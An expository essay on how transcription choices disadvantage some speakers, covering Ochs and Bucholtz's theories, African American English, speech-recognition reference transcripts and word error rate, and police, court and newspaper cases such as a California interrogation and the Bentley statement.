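# Bias in transcription: how written records of speech favour some speakers over others

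## What a transcript is and why its choices involve power

A transcript is a written record of speech, produced by a person or a machine. Courts, police forces, newspapers, broadcasters and researchers all rely on transcripts. A voice carries pitch, speed, pauses and accent, but English spelling and punctuation carry mostly words, so a transcript can't fully reproduce speech and somebody has to decide what goes on the page. Readers who never hear the recording usually take the result for what the speaker said. Bias in transcription arises when those decisions make some speakers look less clear, less educated or less credible than others, or make software work less well for them. Linguists have written about the problem since the late 1970s. It now also concerns the developers of automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded speech into text, because they train and score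 that software on transcripts.

One sentence from a radio discussion shows how much room a transcriber has. In 1992, after the Los Angeles uprising, a Black commentator on a panel about race relations in the United States was describing his encounters with the police. Here are three ways to write what he said:

- I mean, police are always messing with me!
- I mean police always messing with me.
- I mean police always messin' wit' me.

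A newspaper printed the first version. The linguist Mary Bucholtz published the second, her own transcription of the tape, in *The politics of transcription* (2000). The third is invented, in the style of dialogue in a novel.

The newspaper's sentence reads smoothly and keeps the sense, but it adds the word "are", which the speaker did not say, and an exclamation mark that suggests an outburst. His voice actually dropped there, since the full stop in Bucholtz's notation marks falling pitch. Her version keeps his grammar, but a reader who does not know his variety of English may take the absence of "are" for a slip. The invented version also keeps his grammar and hints at an accent. Many English speakers say "messin'" in casual talk, but the spelling makes him look rougher and adds nothing about what he meant. None of the three versions shows how fast he spoke or in what tone.

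### Selection and theory

The linguistic anthropologist Elinor Ochs made the classic statement of the problem in her 1979 chapter "Transcription as Theory". Her central claim was that transcription is "a selective process reflecting theoretical goals and definitions", as quoted in *Transcription* (Davidson, 2009), a review of three decades of writing on the subject.

Selection is unavoidable because people do far more in a conversation than anyone can write down. In *The Regarded Listener*, Johnson and Erickson (2022) transcribed 130 seconds of five kindergarten children telling stories around a table, with separate lines for each child's speech, head movements, gaze and body movements. The transcript ran to about 25 feet of paper and still left things out. Ochs held that a more selective transcript is more useful, since surplus detail makes the page hard to read and can hide what the researcher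 wants to study.

A transcriber's choices reflect theoretical assumptions about talk. Ochs, who studied young children, noticed that adult researchers transcribed children's talk as though it were conversation between adults. Young (2001) explains in *The Entextualization of Talk* how page layout creates this impression. Suppose a mother asks "Where are your shoes?" and her son, busy with a toy train, says "Red one." If his words appear directly under hers, they read as an answer about shoes, though he may have been talking about the train. Ochs pointed out that young children often tune out the other person because they are absorbed, bored or confused, so a layout that presents each line as a reply to the one above relies on an assumption that is often false.

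Columns cause a similar difficulty. Some researchers give each speaker a separate column, side by side. Readers of English start at the left, so the person in the left-hand column tends to look like the one who begins each exchange, while the person on the right seems to respond. If the mother is on the left, the child appears to follow her lead. Ochs suggested putting the child there instead. Bucholtz explains that the reader's habit of giving priority to whatever is on the left then works against the adult's habit of giving priority to the adult. Both layouts contain the same words, but they could give a reader different ideas of who was in charge of the conversation.

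Ochs also saw that such choices can distort what a whole field believes. Small children play with sounds for their own sake, and a transcriber who uses ordinary spelling hides much of this play. *Transcription as theory* (2008), on the research blog talk-in-interaction, quotes Ochs as saying that reports of sound play were rare in the literature, and that she could not tell whether children seldom did it or psycholinguists seldom wrote it down in a form that showed it.

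Theories shape how people transcribe, and Du Bois (1991) argued in *Transcription Design Principles for Spoken Discourse Research* that methods of transcribing also shape theories, by drawing attention to some features of talk and away from others. In *Les effets théoriques des pratiques de transcription* (2000), the linguist Lorenza Mondada describes a resulting danger of circularity. Analysts can write an interpretation into the transcript and then "find" it there during the analysis.

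### Bucholtz's argument

Ochs was writing for researchers about research. Bucholtz applied the idea to settings where a transcript can harm a speaker more directly, including police interrogations and newspapers, and drew a stronger conclusion.

Every transcriber makes two kinds of decision. Interpretive decisions concern what to transcribe, such as which words the recording contains, who spoke them, and which parts to include or mark as unintelligible. Representational decisions concern how to write those words down, such as whether "going to" becomes "gonna", where sentences end, and whether to show pauses. Bucholtz took the distinction from Judith Green and two colleagues, and warned that the two kinds overlap. For example, a transcriber who marks half of someone's remarks "unintelligible" is making a judgement about the recording, but also makes the speaker seem incoherent to readers.

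According to Bucholtz, these decisions depend on the transcript's purpose, its audience, and the transcriber's expectations and beliefs about the speakers. She includes her own decisions in this. When she transcribed the radio panel for a scholarly journal, she chose a fixed-width typeface like the ones in computer manuals, partly to line up overlapping speech and partly to make the speaker's English look like a suitable subject for technical study. She admitted that this might make his speech seem exotic, something only specialists could follow.

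The transcriber's standing relative to the speaker also matters. Young summarises work by the anthropologist Greg Urban, who had two men from an indigenous community in southern Brazil transcribe a recording of a myth told by a village elder. The younger man copied as much of it as he could. The older man, who had often told the myth himself, corrected the speaker, added material and shifted the emphasis. Urban concluded that a copy strays further from the original when the copier is the speaker's equal or has more authority. Two men are weak evidence for a general rule, and their methods differed. The younger man wrote for himself, while the older one repeated the tape syllable by syllable for Urban to write down. Still, people who transcribe for a police force, a newspaper or a university usually have more authority over the written record than the person on the tape.

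Bucholtz argues that readers judge a speaker by the transcript and may attribute the transcriber's choices to the speaker. Her clearest case is an academic study that contrasted the "literate" style of two speakers of standard English with the "oral" style of a man who apparently spoke African American English. The study printed the first two speakers' words in paragraphs, with names, capital letters and ordinary punctuation. It printed the man's words as one undivided block without capitals, and gave him no name. The researcher's transcription choices therefore created part of the contrast that the study was meant to demonstrate.

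From these steps Bucholtz concludes that transcription, as an act of interpretation and representation, "is also an act of power". By power she means that the transcriber decides which version of events, and of the people in them, others will rely on. She says that nobody need intend this. She thinks it unlikely that the police transcriber set out to flatter the officer or that the newspaper meant to diminish the panellist, and she thinks that researchers, too, are often unaware of the biases that affect what they hear. She describes transcription as "always partial, in every sense of that word", meaning both incomplete and one-sided. Since transcribers cannot avoid making choices, she recommends that they state and explain them.

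The steps in the argument are not equally well supported. It is hard to dispute that transcribers must make choices, because even a transcriber who writes down "everything" must decide how to spell it. It is plausible that these choices depend on the transcriber's purpose, audience and beliefs. Bucholtz illustrates this well, but she picked her cases because they display the problem, so they cannot be used to estimate how common it is. The step about readers is a psychological claim that needs experimental evidence. Bucholtz could cite one study, then awaiting publication, in which readers judged people by the unconventional spelling of their words.

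If no transcript is neutral, it is not obvious what entitles anyone to call a particular transcript biased. Bucholtz partly accepts this. She doubts that transcribers can always agree on one correct version, and she asks them to be responsible rather than neutral. In practice, though, she used a videotape to argue that the police transcript had attributed an officer's words to a suspect. Mondada states the position better. She agrees that no transcript is neutral, but holds that the possible choices are not equivalent and that researchers should describe the effects of each one precisely. On that view, a transcriber can be plainly wrong about whether a man said "are", even though no transcript of him will ever be complete.

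### Naturalised and denaturalised transcription

Bucholtz calls the two ends of the range of transcription styles naturalised and denaturalised. Naturalised transcription follows the conventions of written prose, with sentences, commas and paragraphs, and usually leaves out the hesitations and repetitions of talk. It is called naturalised because the page looks so natural that readers don't notice the transcriber's work. Denaturalised transcription keeps features of spoken language, such as "um", restarted sentences, timed pauses and overlapping voices, so it looks strange to anyone used to print. The newspaper's version of the panellist's remark is naturalised, while Bucholtz's full transcript of the discussion, with pauses timed in tenths of a second, is heavily denaturalised.

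Neither style is inherently fair. A naturalised transcript hides the transcriber's rewriting, while a denaturalised one can make normal speech look defective, because nearly everybody stumbles and repeats words when talking but hardly anybody is used to seeing it in print. Bucholtz compares two studies that set out to show that people with mental disabilities use language competently. One respelled the words of a man with an intellectual disability so heavily that they became almost unreadable; the linguist Dennis Preston guessed that one line meant "With, uh, one boat you hold on; don't let go". The other printed the words of a speaker diagnosed with psychosis as fluent, even eloquent, prose. The first style weakened its study's argument and the second strengthened it, and in both studies readers were responding to the transcriber's decisions as well as to the speaker's ability.

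English-language editors are not alone in tidying speech. Young describes the anthropologist John Haviland's work in the highlands of Chiapas, Mexico, with Tzotzil speakers who had never seen their language in writing. When they wrote down recorded gossip, they too removed hesitations and false starts, along with much of the speakers' competition for turns to talk.

Some later authors use the two terms the other way round. Oliver, Serovich and Mason (2005), in *Constraints and Opportunities with Interview Transcription*, apply "naturalism" to transcripts that capture every utterance in as much detail as possible, and "denaturalism" to transcripts with grammar corrected, stutters and pauses removed, and accents standardised. Their naturalism is therefore close to Bucholtz's denaturalised transcription. Davidson sets out both pairs of terms one after the other, which makes the reversal plain.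 The terms here always have Bucholtz's meaning.

Denaturalism, as Oliver and colleagues use the term, also combines two operations that are better kept apart, cleaning and standardising. Cleaning means removing fillers, repetitions and false starts while leaving the grammar alone. Standardising means rewriting a speaker's dialect grammar or wording as standard language. Normalising is the general word for both. Deleting an "um" from the panellist's remark would be cleaning, and would treat him much like any other speaker. Inserting "are" is standardising, which a transcriber has occasion to do only to people who speak a dialect.

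### Standard language and African American English

A variety is any form of a language. The standard language is the variety that schools, courts and publishers treat as correct, and its position comes from those institutions. Linguists do not find it more logical or expressive than other varieties. "Dialect" here means a non-standard variety and implies no defect.

African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many African Americans speak, comes up more than any other dialect in research on transcription. Older sources, including Bucholtz, call it African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Black English. Three of its features cause transcribers particular trouble.

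The null copula is the regular absence of "is" or "are", as in "she happy" or the panellist's "police always messing with me". Broadly, speakers of AAE can leave the verb out where speakers of standard English could shorten it to "'s" or "'re". They do not leave it out at the end of "I know where she is", where standard English does not allow the shortening either. Speakers may also keep the verb, so the same person can say "she happy" and "she's happy" within a minute, and a transcriber has to listen for which one it was.

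Habitual *be* marks repeated action. "He be working" means that he works regularly, whether or not he is working now. A transcriber who replaces it with "he is working" writes correct standard English but changes the meaning.

Consonant cluster reduction is a pronunciation feature in which the speaker drops the last of two or more consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes" and "old" like "ol". All English speakers do this at times, typically when the next word begins with a consonant, as in "last night", but speakers of AAE do it more often and in more positions. Usually a transcriber can write "test" and lose nothing that matters, just as ordinary spelling ignores many other details of everyone's speech. The past tense is harder to transcribe, because "passed" ends in the sounds "st" and without the "t" it sounds the same as "pass". The transcriber then has to decide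 whether the speaker used a past tense and dropped a sound, or used a form without the past ending, and the recording may not make clear which.

### Reference transcripts and the word error rate

A person who reads "he is working" may suspect that an editor changed the speaker's words, but a speech recogniser has no such check. Developers build one from a large number of recordings, each paired with a human transcript called the reference transcript. The program takes in a recording as a long series of numbers and outputs probabilities for different pieces of text. During training, an automatic procedure compares this output with the reference and slightly adjusts the program's internal settings to make the reference text more probable. After many rounds, the program can produce text for recordings that nobody has transcribed.

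The procedure treats the reference as correct by definition. If transcribers regularly wrote "are" where AAE speakers had not said it, the adjustments push the program towards writing "are" there too. If some transcribers inserted the word and others did not, the program learns an inconsistent mixture of the two.

Developers also need reference transcripts to measure how good the finished program is. They run it on recordings they kept out of training and compare its text with the reference, usually by the word error rate (WER). Scoring software lines up the two texts and counts the fewest changes that would turn one into the other:

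WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program substituted, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the reference. A lower rate is better, and the rate can go above 100% because insertions count.

Take Bucholtz's version of the panellist's remark as the reference, "I mean police always messing with me", which has seven words. Suppose that the recogniser puts out "I mean police are always messing with me". It has inserted one word:

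WER = (0 + 0 + 1) / 7 = 0.14, or 14%

If the newspaper's eight-word sentence is the reference and punctuation is ignored, the same output has a word error rate of 0%. A recogniser that transcribed exactly what the man said would have one deletion, a rate of 12.5%.

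## Deciding what was said and who said it

Before deciding on grammar and spelling, a transcriber has to decide which words a recording contains and who said them. This is easy with a clear recording of one person. It is harder with a police interview, where people mumble, interrupt and talk over each other. A court may also rely on the transcript when it decides whether somebody committed a crime. Bucholtz's main example of this kind of decision comes from a police interview.

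### A burglary interrogation in California

In 1995 a public defender asked her to compare the videotape of a client's interrogation with the police transcript, which came from a transcription service that often worked for the local police. The client had confessed to burglary, but his lawyer believed that the officer had coerced the confession and ignored his attempt to use his right to remain silent. American courts can exclude a confession that police obtained through pressure or improper promises, so it mattered exactly what the officer had offered and when.

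The client's fiancée was also in custody, and he wanted to protect her. When the officer briefly left the room, the client murmured that he would tell "the whole thing" for just one kiss. Bucholtz concluded that the officer had exploited his emotional state and taken up the offer of a trade, and that most of the trading was missing from the police transcript. These are the main differences between the two versions:

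| Police transcript | Bucholtz's transcript |
|---|---|
| Client: "see you got to understand" | Officer: "See you got to understand" |
| Officer: "(Unintelligible.)" | Client: "Do me one favor, man, that's it." Officer: "Yeah?" |
| Officer: "I'm not going to make you deal with anybody" | Officer: "I'm not going to make a deal with anybody" |
| Officer: "I'll do that for you. (Unintelligible.)" | Officer: "I'll do that for you." Client: "Promise?" Officer: "Not before we talk." |

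The transcript replaces most of the bargaining with the word "unintelligible". Besides the request for a favour, Bucholtz heard the officer ask whether they were now going to talk about "the other part", and the client reply by asking what the officers would do for him. Without these lines, the client seems to volunteer to tell "every single thing" and to mention the kiss as an afterthought, but when they are restored, the confession looks like one half of an exchange.

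Writing "unintelligible" is often honest, but it depends on how long the transcriber keeps listening and how sure they want to be, and readers cannot tell how hard the transcriber tried. Bucholtz worked from a poor third-generation copy of the tape and could still fill many of the gaps in the police transcript. But where the police transcript has the officer saying the word "house", hers marks the spot as unintelligible. She does not discuss this difference, though the word might matter in a burglary case.

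The line "See you got to understand" comes just before the client's offer. If the client said it, he is explaining himself to an officer who listens, but if the officer said it, he is starting to set terms. Bucholtz gave it to the officer because he uses nearly the same phrase twice in the next few lines, which both transcripts agree are his. That evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since on the police version the officer could have been echoing the client the first time. Comparing the voices would be better evidence, but she does not say whether she did so. The service also left "you got" in the line it gave to the client but wrote the officer's equivalent as "you've got".

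One word separates "make you deal" from "make a deal". In the police version, the officer reassures the client that he won't have to face other people. In Bucholtz's version, the officer is bargaining and won't make a deal until he knows what he is dealing with. Her argument is strong, because nobody in the conversation has mentioned other people the client might have to face. This problem with the police version is easy to miss because there are gaps just before the line, and a reader can assume that one of them contains the explanation.

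The last difference bears most directly on coercion. In the police transcript, the officer agrees to arrange the kiss and gives his word, without conditions. In Bucholtz's, the client asks him to promise and he answers "Not before we talk", so the kiss depends on the client talking first. When the client says "Huh?", the officer replies "You've got my word" without repeating the condition. By leaving the condition out, the police version makes him look like a kind man who keeps his promises.

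### How much the case proves

The public defender argued in a brief that the officer had behaved coercively, and the judge received a revised transcript. The district attorney argued that the client had confessed freely, and won. The court convicted the client and imposed a life sentence, which California's "three strikes" law required for people convicted of three felonies.

Bucholtz calls the consequences of transcription in this case "clearcut". The stakes were clear, but the outcome does not show that the errors caused the conviction, because the court had the corrections. The corrections may have hurt the client as well as helped him. Even the uncorrected police transcript has him asking for a kiss and the officer agreeing, so a careful reader could already see an exchange. The restored lines show the client proposing the deal himself, which a prosecutor could present as a sign that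 he confessed willingly. Bucholtz does not report the judge's reasoning, so this is only a guess.

Her own transcript has weaknesses, and she lists most of them. Only the public defender checked it, and his agreement adds little because he badly wanted it to be right and knew what he was supposed to hear. She also left the police version unchanged wherever it did no harm to the client, even where she heard something different. She and the lawyer did this to keep the judge's attention on the points that had legal consequences, which is sensible in a courtroom. The comparison therefore cannot show that the service's mistakes generally favoured the officer, because she had no reason to report mistakes that favoured the client.

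Bucholtz never asked the client what he had said. She regards this as the greatest limitation politically, since lawyers and consultants chose his defence without him. Not asking him also lost evidence. He had an interest in the answer, as his lawyer did, but he knew his own speech better than anyone else in the case.

The case is weaker evidence about dialect than about police authority. The client spoke AAE and the officer a western variety of American English, and the lawyer suspected that the difference had contributed to a violation of the client's rights. Bucholtz explored this in an earlier transcript with more pronunciation detail, but the published comparison does not show whether a suspect who spoke standard English would have fared better, only that several doubtful decisions helped the officer.

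### Police questions in a suspect's mouth

One interrogation is weak evidence about police records in general, so Bucholtz cites *The official version* (1996) by the British forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard. According to her summary, Coulthard found that police records of interviews often present the officer as caring and the conversation as friendly, which plays down any pressure on the suspect.

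Another of his studies concerns attribution on a much larger scale. In November 1952 police caught two teenagers, Derek Bentley and Chris Craig, on the roof of a London warehouse. Bentley surrendered immediately. Craig kept shooting and killed a policeman while Bentley was under arrest. To convict Bentley of murder, the prosecution had to show that he knew Craig had a gun and had urged him to use it. Three officers swore that Bentley had dictated his statement without any help. Bentley said that some of it consisted of their questions and his replies, written up as his own story.

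The disagreement mattered because of one sentence, "I did not know he was going to use the gun", which comes before the first shot in the statement. The judge told the jury that its position and the words "the gun" implied that Bentley had known about the gun all along. Coulthard argues in *… and then …* that the sentence was probably the answer to a question, because people telling a story rarely mention things that did not happen unless the listener would have expected them. Bentley's statement contains several negatives with no such purpose, including "There was nobody else there at the time". If an officer asked about "the gun" at that point, the officer chose both the wording and the position that the judge held against Bentley.

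Coulthard also counted how often "then" was used to refer to time. It appears 11 times in Bentley's 588-word statement, or once every 53 words. In statements by three police officers it appeared once every 78 words, and in statements by three ordinary witnesses once in about 930 words. Six statements are a small sample, and word counts cannot recover the missing questions. The practice of rewriting questions and answers as a first-person statement is better documented. In a murder case the following year, a senior officer told the court that if he asked a man whether he had worn his shoes on a certain Sunday and the man said "Yes", he would write down "On that Sunday I wore my shoes".

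The state executed Bentley soon after his trial, and his family got the conviction overturned in 1998. According to Coulthard (2002), a spate of claims that police had invented suspects' words, known as "verballing", had by then led to the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Since that Act, police in England have had to record interviews whenever possible, so a defence lawyer who thinks someone else may have supplied a line can check the recording.

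### Recordings of former slaves

Scholars who have no connection to the police and can replay a recording many times also hear it differently from one another. In 1991 Guy Bailey, Natalie Maynor and Patricia Cukor-Avila published *The Emergence of Black English*, which was based on recordings of elderly people who had been born into slavery. The editors transcribed the recordings and sent the transcripts for analysis to specialists, who disagreed about where African American English came from. Some traced it to the dialects of settlers from the British Isles. Others thought it was also shaped by a creole, a language that forms when people adopt a common language and largely restructure it.

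Some of the specialists disputed the editors' transcriptions. *The problem of scholarly predisposition*, Wald's (1995) review of the book, followed up these disputes and, as Bucholtz reports, showed that they often had consequences for the theories. Wald thought that scholars' existing leanings influence what they hear, usually without their noticing.

The poor sound of the recordings left a lot of room for this. *Early Recordings of African Americans*, a chapter on the same material, describes discs from the 1930s that captured high-pitched sound badly, especially above 2,000 hertz. The hiss of an "s" is mostly high-pitched. Consonants are also quieter than vowels, so crackle covers them easily. On such a disc a listener may be unable to tell "he work" from "he works". Linguists count the presence or absence of that "s", among other features, when they compare early AAE with other varieties.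 A transcriber who expects the ending will tend to write it, and an analyst will then count it as a fact about the speaker, which is the circularity that Mondada warned about.

Some differences go beyond a single consonant. In his paper *Gone with the wind*, David Sutcliffe (1998) listened again to Laura Smalley, a Texan whose words the book gives as "where they work at". He heard "where I duh work at", meaning "where I used to work", with "duh" as a creole marker of continuing or habitual action. He preferred this reading because Smalley was the only employee she was talking about, so "they" made no sense, and because the supposed "where" ended in a separate high-pitched vowel that does not belong in that word.

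Sutcliffe acknowledges that he passed over the sentence on first hearing, and he recommends that transcribers expect creole forms to occur. Expecting them can improve a transcript, since people easily miss what they do not expect, but it can also make a listener hear creole forms that are not there. He found perhaps ten unmistakable cases of this "duh", against many hundreds where the same syllable had an ordinary use, such as standing for "to". His reading of Smalley's sentence fits the context better than the printed one, but it would be more convincing if a listener with no position on the creole question had reached it independently.

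### Errors that listening can settle

The same recordings show that some transcripts are more accurate than others, even if trained scholars hear what their theories suggest. The Library of Congress published a transcript in which an interviewer, asked about his colleague, replies "We're sadly together now". Anyone who plays the disc can hear that he said "We're traveling together now", according to *Early Recordings of African Americans*. The book's transcript of another interview has "unintelligible" where the interviewer was naming Robert Ripley's *Believe It or Not*, a collection of amazing facts. Sutcliffe recognised the title, but none of the book's transcribers had. No theory of AAE depends on either correction, and scholars on both sides of the creole debate can check them.

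When a final "s" is faint on a damaged disc, more listening may never settle whether the speaker said it, and an accurate transcript records that doubt.

Most of the disputed lines in the burglary case look like errors that could be settled by listening to the original videotape, which would be clearer than Bucholtz's copy, and two men in a room are usually easy to tell apart. But even experts can fail to transcribe very poor recordings reliably. Helen Fraser (2022), in *A Framework for Deciding How to Create and Evaluate Transcripts*, reports an experiment by Love and Wright (2021) in which eight expert transcribers worked on the same indistinct recording and produced eight substantially different transcripts. She argues that courts need a way to certify that some recordings cannot be reliably transcribed.

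Expectation is most dangerous with such recordings, because listeners who cannot make out the sounds rely on what they know about the situation. *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts*, Lauren Harrington's written evidence to a House of Lords committee, describes a recording in which police thought the speakers were discussing quantities of drugs. An independent expert found that they were talking about how much they could lift in the gym. Harrington adds that police transcripts sometimes include words where the recording contains no speech. Inventing words can do more harm than needlessly marking speech "unintelligible", because an invented phrase may become evidence.

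### A procedure for disputed recordings

Britain has no official standard for how experts should transcribe difficult recordings. But an international survey cited by Harrington found that experts use largely similar methods. They write several drafts and, where possible, involve two or more people. Together with the failures described above, these methods suggest a procedure that a police force, court or research team could follow.

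At least two people who work for neither side should transcribe the recording separately, without seeing any existing transcript. They should start without knowing what the case is about. Fraser objects to withholding all context permanently, because reliable information helps people hear correctly, as the title of Ripley's collection did. Harrington describes a compromise in which experts receive relevant facts in stages, typically after several drafts. In the burglary case, the listeners could eventually have learned the undisputed fact that the client had a fiancée in custody, but not that his lawyer suspected a deal. If the early drafts are kept, readers can see which words the transcribers heard only after learning something new.

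Agreement between listeners is good evidence but not proof. All the transcribers of *The Emergence of Black English* missed *Believe It or Not* because none of them had the relevant knowledge. At least one listener should therefore know the speaker's variety well. If possible, the team should also ask the speaker and record the answer separately as the speaker's own account.

Words can go into the final transcript unmarked if the drafts agree on them, but where the drafts differ, the transcript should print both readings, for instance "I'm not going to make [a / you] deal with anybody". A passage should be marked "unintelligible" only if every listener tried and failed to make it out, and the transcript should give the time and length of the gap so that others can try again.

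Transcribers should assign speakers in a second pass through the recording, after working out the words. A transcriber who does both at once is likely to give each line to the person expected to say it, and can therefore attribute an officer's words to a suspect. The second pass should rely on the voice, and on video if there is any. A line that remains doubtful should be labelled "speaker uncertain", whether a person or a program made the first attempt, since software that separates speakers also makes mistakes. Interview transcripts should always include the questions, for the reason Bentley's statement shows.

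This procedure is slow. An expert whom Harrington consulted said that indistinct audio can take 60 to 100 times its own length to transcribe. English police forces produce thousands of interview transcripts a year, and *For the Record*, a research project on them, notes that administrative staff do the work. Nobody could apply the full procedure to every interview, but courts could require it for passages that one side disputes or that the prosecution relies on.

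Disputes arise only if somebody compares the transcript with the recording, as the Californian public defender arranged. Fraser notes that lawyers short of time often skip this step. Those who do check usually read the transcript as they listen, which can lead them to hear whatever it contains. In England the jury may not hear the recording either. Kate Haworth, a linguist and former barrister, told the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Police transcription* (2025) inquiry that the prosecution usually reads extracts aloud. A barrister takes one part and a police officer, who may have had nothing to do with the interview, takes the other. Lord Blencathra, who introduced the regulations on taping interviews as a Home Office minister in the 1990s, told her he had assumed that courts would play the tapes.

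Fraser told the same committee that courts should always play the audio and use the transcript as an aid, much like subtitles. James Tompkinson, who has worked with Haworth, pointed out that a transcriber with good headphones can replay a phrase many times, while jurors may hear it once through loudspeakers in an echoing room and wonder why they cannot hear the words on the page. He recommended giving jurors listening conditions close to the transcriber's.

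## Deciding whether to correct a speaker's grammar

Once transcribers know which words a speaker used, they must still decide whether to print them as spoken. Many editors and court reporters correct the grammar, often because they think it helps the speaker. Bucholtz could study this closely because she had both a recording and the newspaper's version of the radio discussion that produced the remark about police "always messing with me".

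### The radio panel in print

The discussion aired on public radio after a jury with no Black members acquitted police officers charged with brutality against a Black motorist, Rodney King. The verdict had set off the uprising in Los Angeles. A large daily newspaper sponsored the panel and printed a transcript. The six panellists were prominent commentators and activists on African American issues. Bucholtz focuses on the one who spoke African American English (AAE) during the programme, whom she calls JM.

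The newspaper cut 67 lines from the middle of one of JM's turns. Lines in her transcript are short, often three or four words, but these covered two of his ten topics. JM had described well-to-do Black people, out of touch with community issues, who had been calling him about the incident, and had then said that the verdict hurt elderly African Americans most because they had worked for justice for a long time. He next said that police brutality and the judicial system had caused this hurt, and that the riot was only a result. In the newspaper, "I'm not talking about the riot" comes directly after a remark about people watching the videotape of the beating in disbelief, with nothing leading up to it and no mention of the hurt he was explaining.

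Cuts like this especially damage JM's way of arguing. He puts each topic next to the one it develops from and uses few linking phrases, a style called topic association that is common among AAE speakers. Listeners work out the connection from the order, so removing a step from the middle breaks that connection. Bucholtz thinks the newspaper cut the lines to save space, but concludes that the cuts make JM look less rational than he sounds on the tape. She also says the newspaper accommodated the standard English speakers' way of organising talk but not his. She may be right, but she does not print any other panellist's turn beside the recording, so readers cannot check whether the others lost as much.

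The transcriber also changed his grammar, though not consistently:

| What JM said | What the newspaper printed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "police always messing with me" | "police are always messing with me!" | adds "are" |
| "You got to choose your side" | "You've got to choose your side" | adds "have" |
| "What you got to do to get a conviction" | "What do you got to do to get a conviction?" | adds "do" |
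| "you're either part of the problem" | "You are either part of the problem" | expands a standard contraction |
| "folks ain't going to forget this" | "Folks just ain't going to forget this" | keeps "ain't", adds "just" |

"What do you got to do" is neither what JM said nor standard written English. "You are either part of the problem" changes wording that was already correct and makes him sound stiff. Near the start of the turn he says "it ain't going to go away" and soon afterwards repeats the point as "It's not going to go away". The newspaper kept the first version and dropped the second, although a transcriber trying to print standard English could have used the second without changing JM's words.

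The newspaper's copy editor told Bucholtz that when sources use "broken English", the staff try to "turn it into the best English possible". This policy explains "are" but not "ain't", so she infers that the transcriber was following two conflicting rules, one to standardise the speech, especially by filling in words that seem to be missing, and the other to preserve its original flavour. Novelists similarly scatter dialect through dialogue to suggest a type of person. Here the type was a plain-talking man in the street, but JM was a doctoral candidate who later wrote a well-regarded book and won a MacArthur "genius" grant.

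The editor never mentioned flavour, and there is a more ordinary explanation. Someone cutting repetitions for length would keep the first statement of a point and delete the second, regardless of grammar. Every grammatical change in the table also adds something rather than replacing one word with another, so the transcriber may have found it easier to add words than to swap them. Either way, readers saw a man who says "ain't" in otherwise tidy sentences, and could not know that the newspaper had partly created the mixture.

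### Who gets corrected

Court reporters are supposed to take down everything said in a hearing, but they also correct grammar. According to Bucholtz's summary, Anne Graffam Walker reported in 1990 that they standardised the speech of judges and lawyers but not that of lay witnesses or others without institutional prestige. A review of the book containing Walker's chapter, on the Barnes & Noble site, adds that court reporters disagreed about how to handle dialect, and that the appeal judges who depended on their transcripts appeared to be unaware of the debate. These judges were therefore comparing edited speech with unedited speech, and a lawyer who had stumbled through a question would look more able than a witness who had stumbled through the answer.

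Witnesses' exact words are evidence, which is a good reason not to correct them. Some transcription guides now tell transcribers to treat witnesses and lawyers differently. Under DBF's *Clean Verbatim*, a guide for legal transcribers, transcribers keep a full record of the witness in a deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial) but remove false starts and other inessential speech from attorneys and investigators. Parrot's *Clean Verbatim* has the same rule. This is cleaning rather than standardising, but it has the effect that Walker described, and it can remove words that matter. In one of Parrot's examples, a lawyer starts with "You said you were driving", breaks off, and asks whether the witness was driving with the sunroof open. The cleaned version keeps only the question. The deleted words told the witness what the witness had supposedly already said, which could matter to a court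 deciding whether the lawyer had put words in the witness's mouth. A full record of both speakers would avoid the problem.

Bucholtz thought she had found the same inequality in the burglary interrogation, where the police transcript gives the client "you got to understand" and the officer "you've got to understand". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because her own transcript also has the officer saying "you've got" in the same two places. She may have heard the "'ve" there, in which case the transcription service had corrected nothing, or she may have kept the service's wording, as she did in other places where it did the client no harm. The two transcripts can't show which happened, though the videotape might.

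Newspapers have tended to correct the grammar of ordinary people but not officials, whereas court transcripts improve officials' speech. *What does a reporter do when a source rambles, misspeaks* (2015) reprints a quotation from Ellyn Ferguson, a regional reporter for Gannett News Service, who fixes grammar "especially with average, ordinary people". She wanted information from them and did not want to make them look like idiots. White House reporters at the *Washington Post* told the newspaper's ombudsman that they did not change President George W. Bush's grammar, though they might quote a fragment or use an ellipsis.

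On one day in July 2007, the *Washington Post*'s sports section printed two versions of the same remark by Clinton Portis, a Washington football player. The paper's ombudsman, Deborah Howell (2007), wrote *Quote, Unquote* in response. She reported that Howard Bryant's story had "I don't know how anybody feels" and Mike Wise's column had "I don't know how nobody feel". Wise had the words on tape, but before his column reached the website, someone changed his accurate quotation to match Bryant's corrected one without consulting him. Bryant had never heard of the *Post*'s policy that words inside quotation marks should be exactly what the person said.

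Both reporters defended their approach as fair. Bryant, who is African American, was convinced reporters instinctively tidied the speech of white players from the South, so he corrected the grammar of both the team's white coach, Joe Gibbs, and the athletes. Wise thought correction robbed people of their personality, and wanted to quote the ageing white coach and the young Black athlete as they sounded. Either policy would treat the two men alike if everyone at the newspaper followed it. The *Post*'s written rule matched Wise's practice, but its sports section habitually followed Bryant's, so the grammar readers saw depended on who wrote the story. Howell sided with the written rule and asked the newspaper to restore Wise's version.

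### When a correction changes the meaning

Adding "are" to JM's remark about the police changes only its tone, making him sound a little more formal and a little less like himself. The wrong verb could change the meaning. For example, "police were always messing with me" would move his complaint into the past.

Habitual *be* is different, because the word an editor is most likely to remove shows that something happens repeatedly. Thomas Ferrick, who covered poverty for the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, told Carvajal (1991) that he tried to print sentences such as "I be waiting" and "I be dreaming", but his editors changed them. *How much tampering with quotations can journalists ethically do?* does not report what they printed instead. If they printed "I'm waiting", they changed a repeated action into one happening at that moment. "I'm always waiting" would be nearer, though "always" may be stronger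 than the speaker intended. In a story about poverty, it matters whether a woman is waiting at the benefits office today or has to wait every time she goes.

Correcting a witness's grammar could mislead a court. Suppose a witness to a burglary says of a neighbour, "She be leaving the door unlocked." The witness is describing a habit and may know nothing about the night in question. "She's leaving the door unlocked" sounds like something the witness saw, and "She left the door unlocked" is a claim about a single occasion. All three sentences are grammatical in their own varieties, so a reader of the corrected transcript would have no reason to suspect a change.

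People who correct a speaker's grammar also tend to change other words. The *Post*'s assistant managing editor for sport told Howell that sportswriters' minor fixes changed the grammar but not the meaning. However, Wise quoted Portis as saying that he did not know "what nobody doing", while Bryant's version was "what anyone else is going through". Correcting only the grammar would have given "what anybody is doing". "Going through" suggests that the other players were having a hard time, which Portis did not say on the tape.

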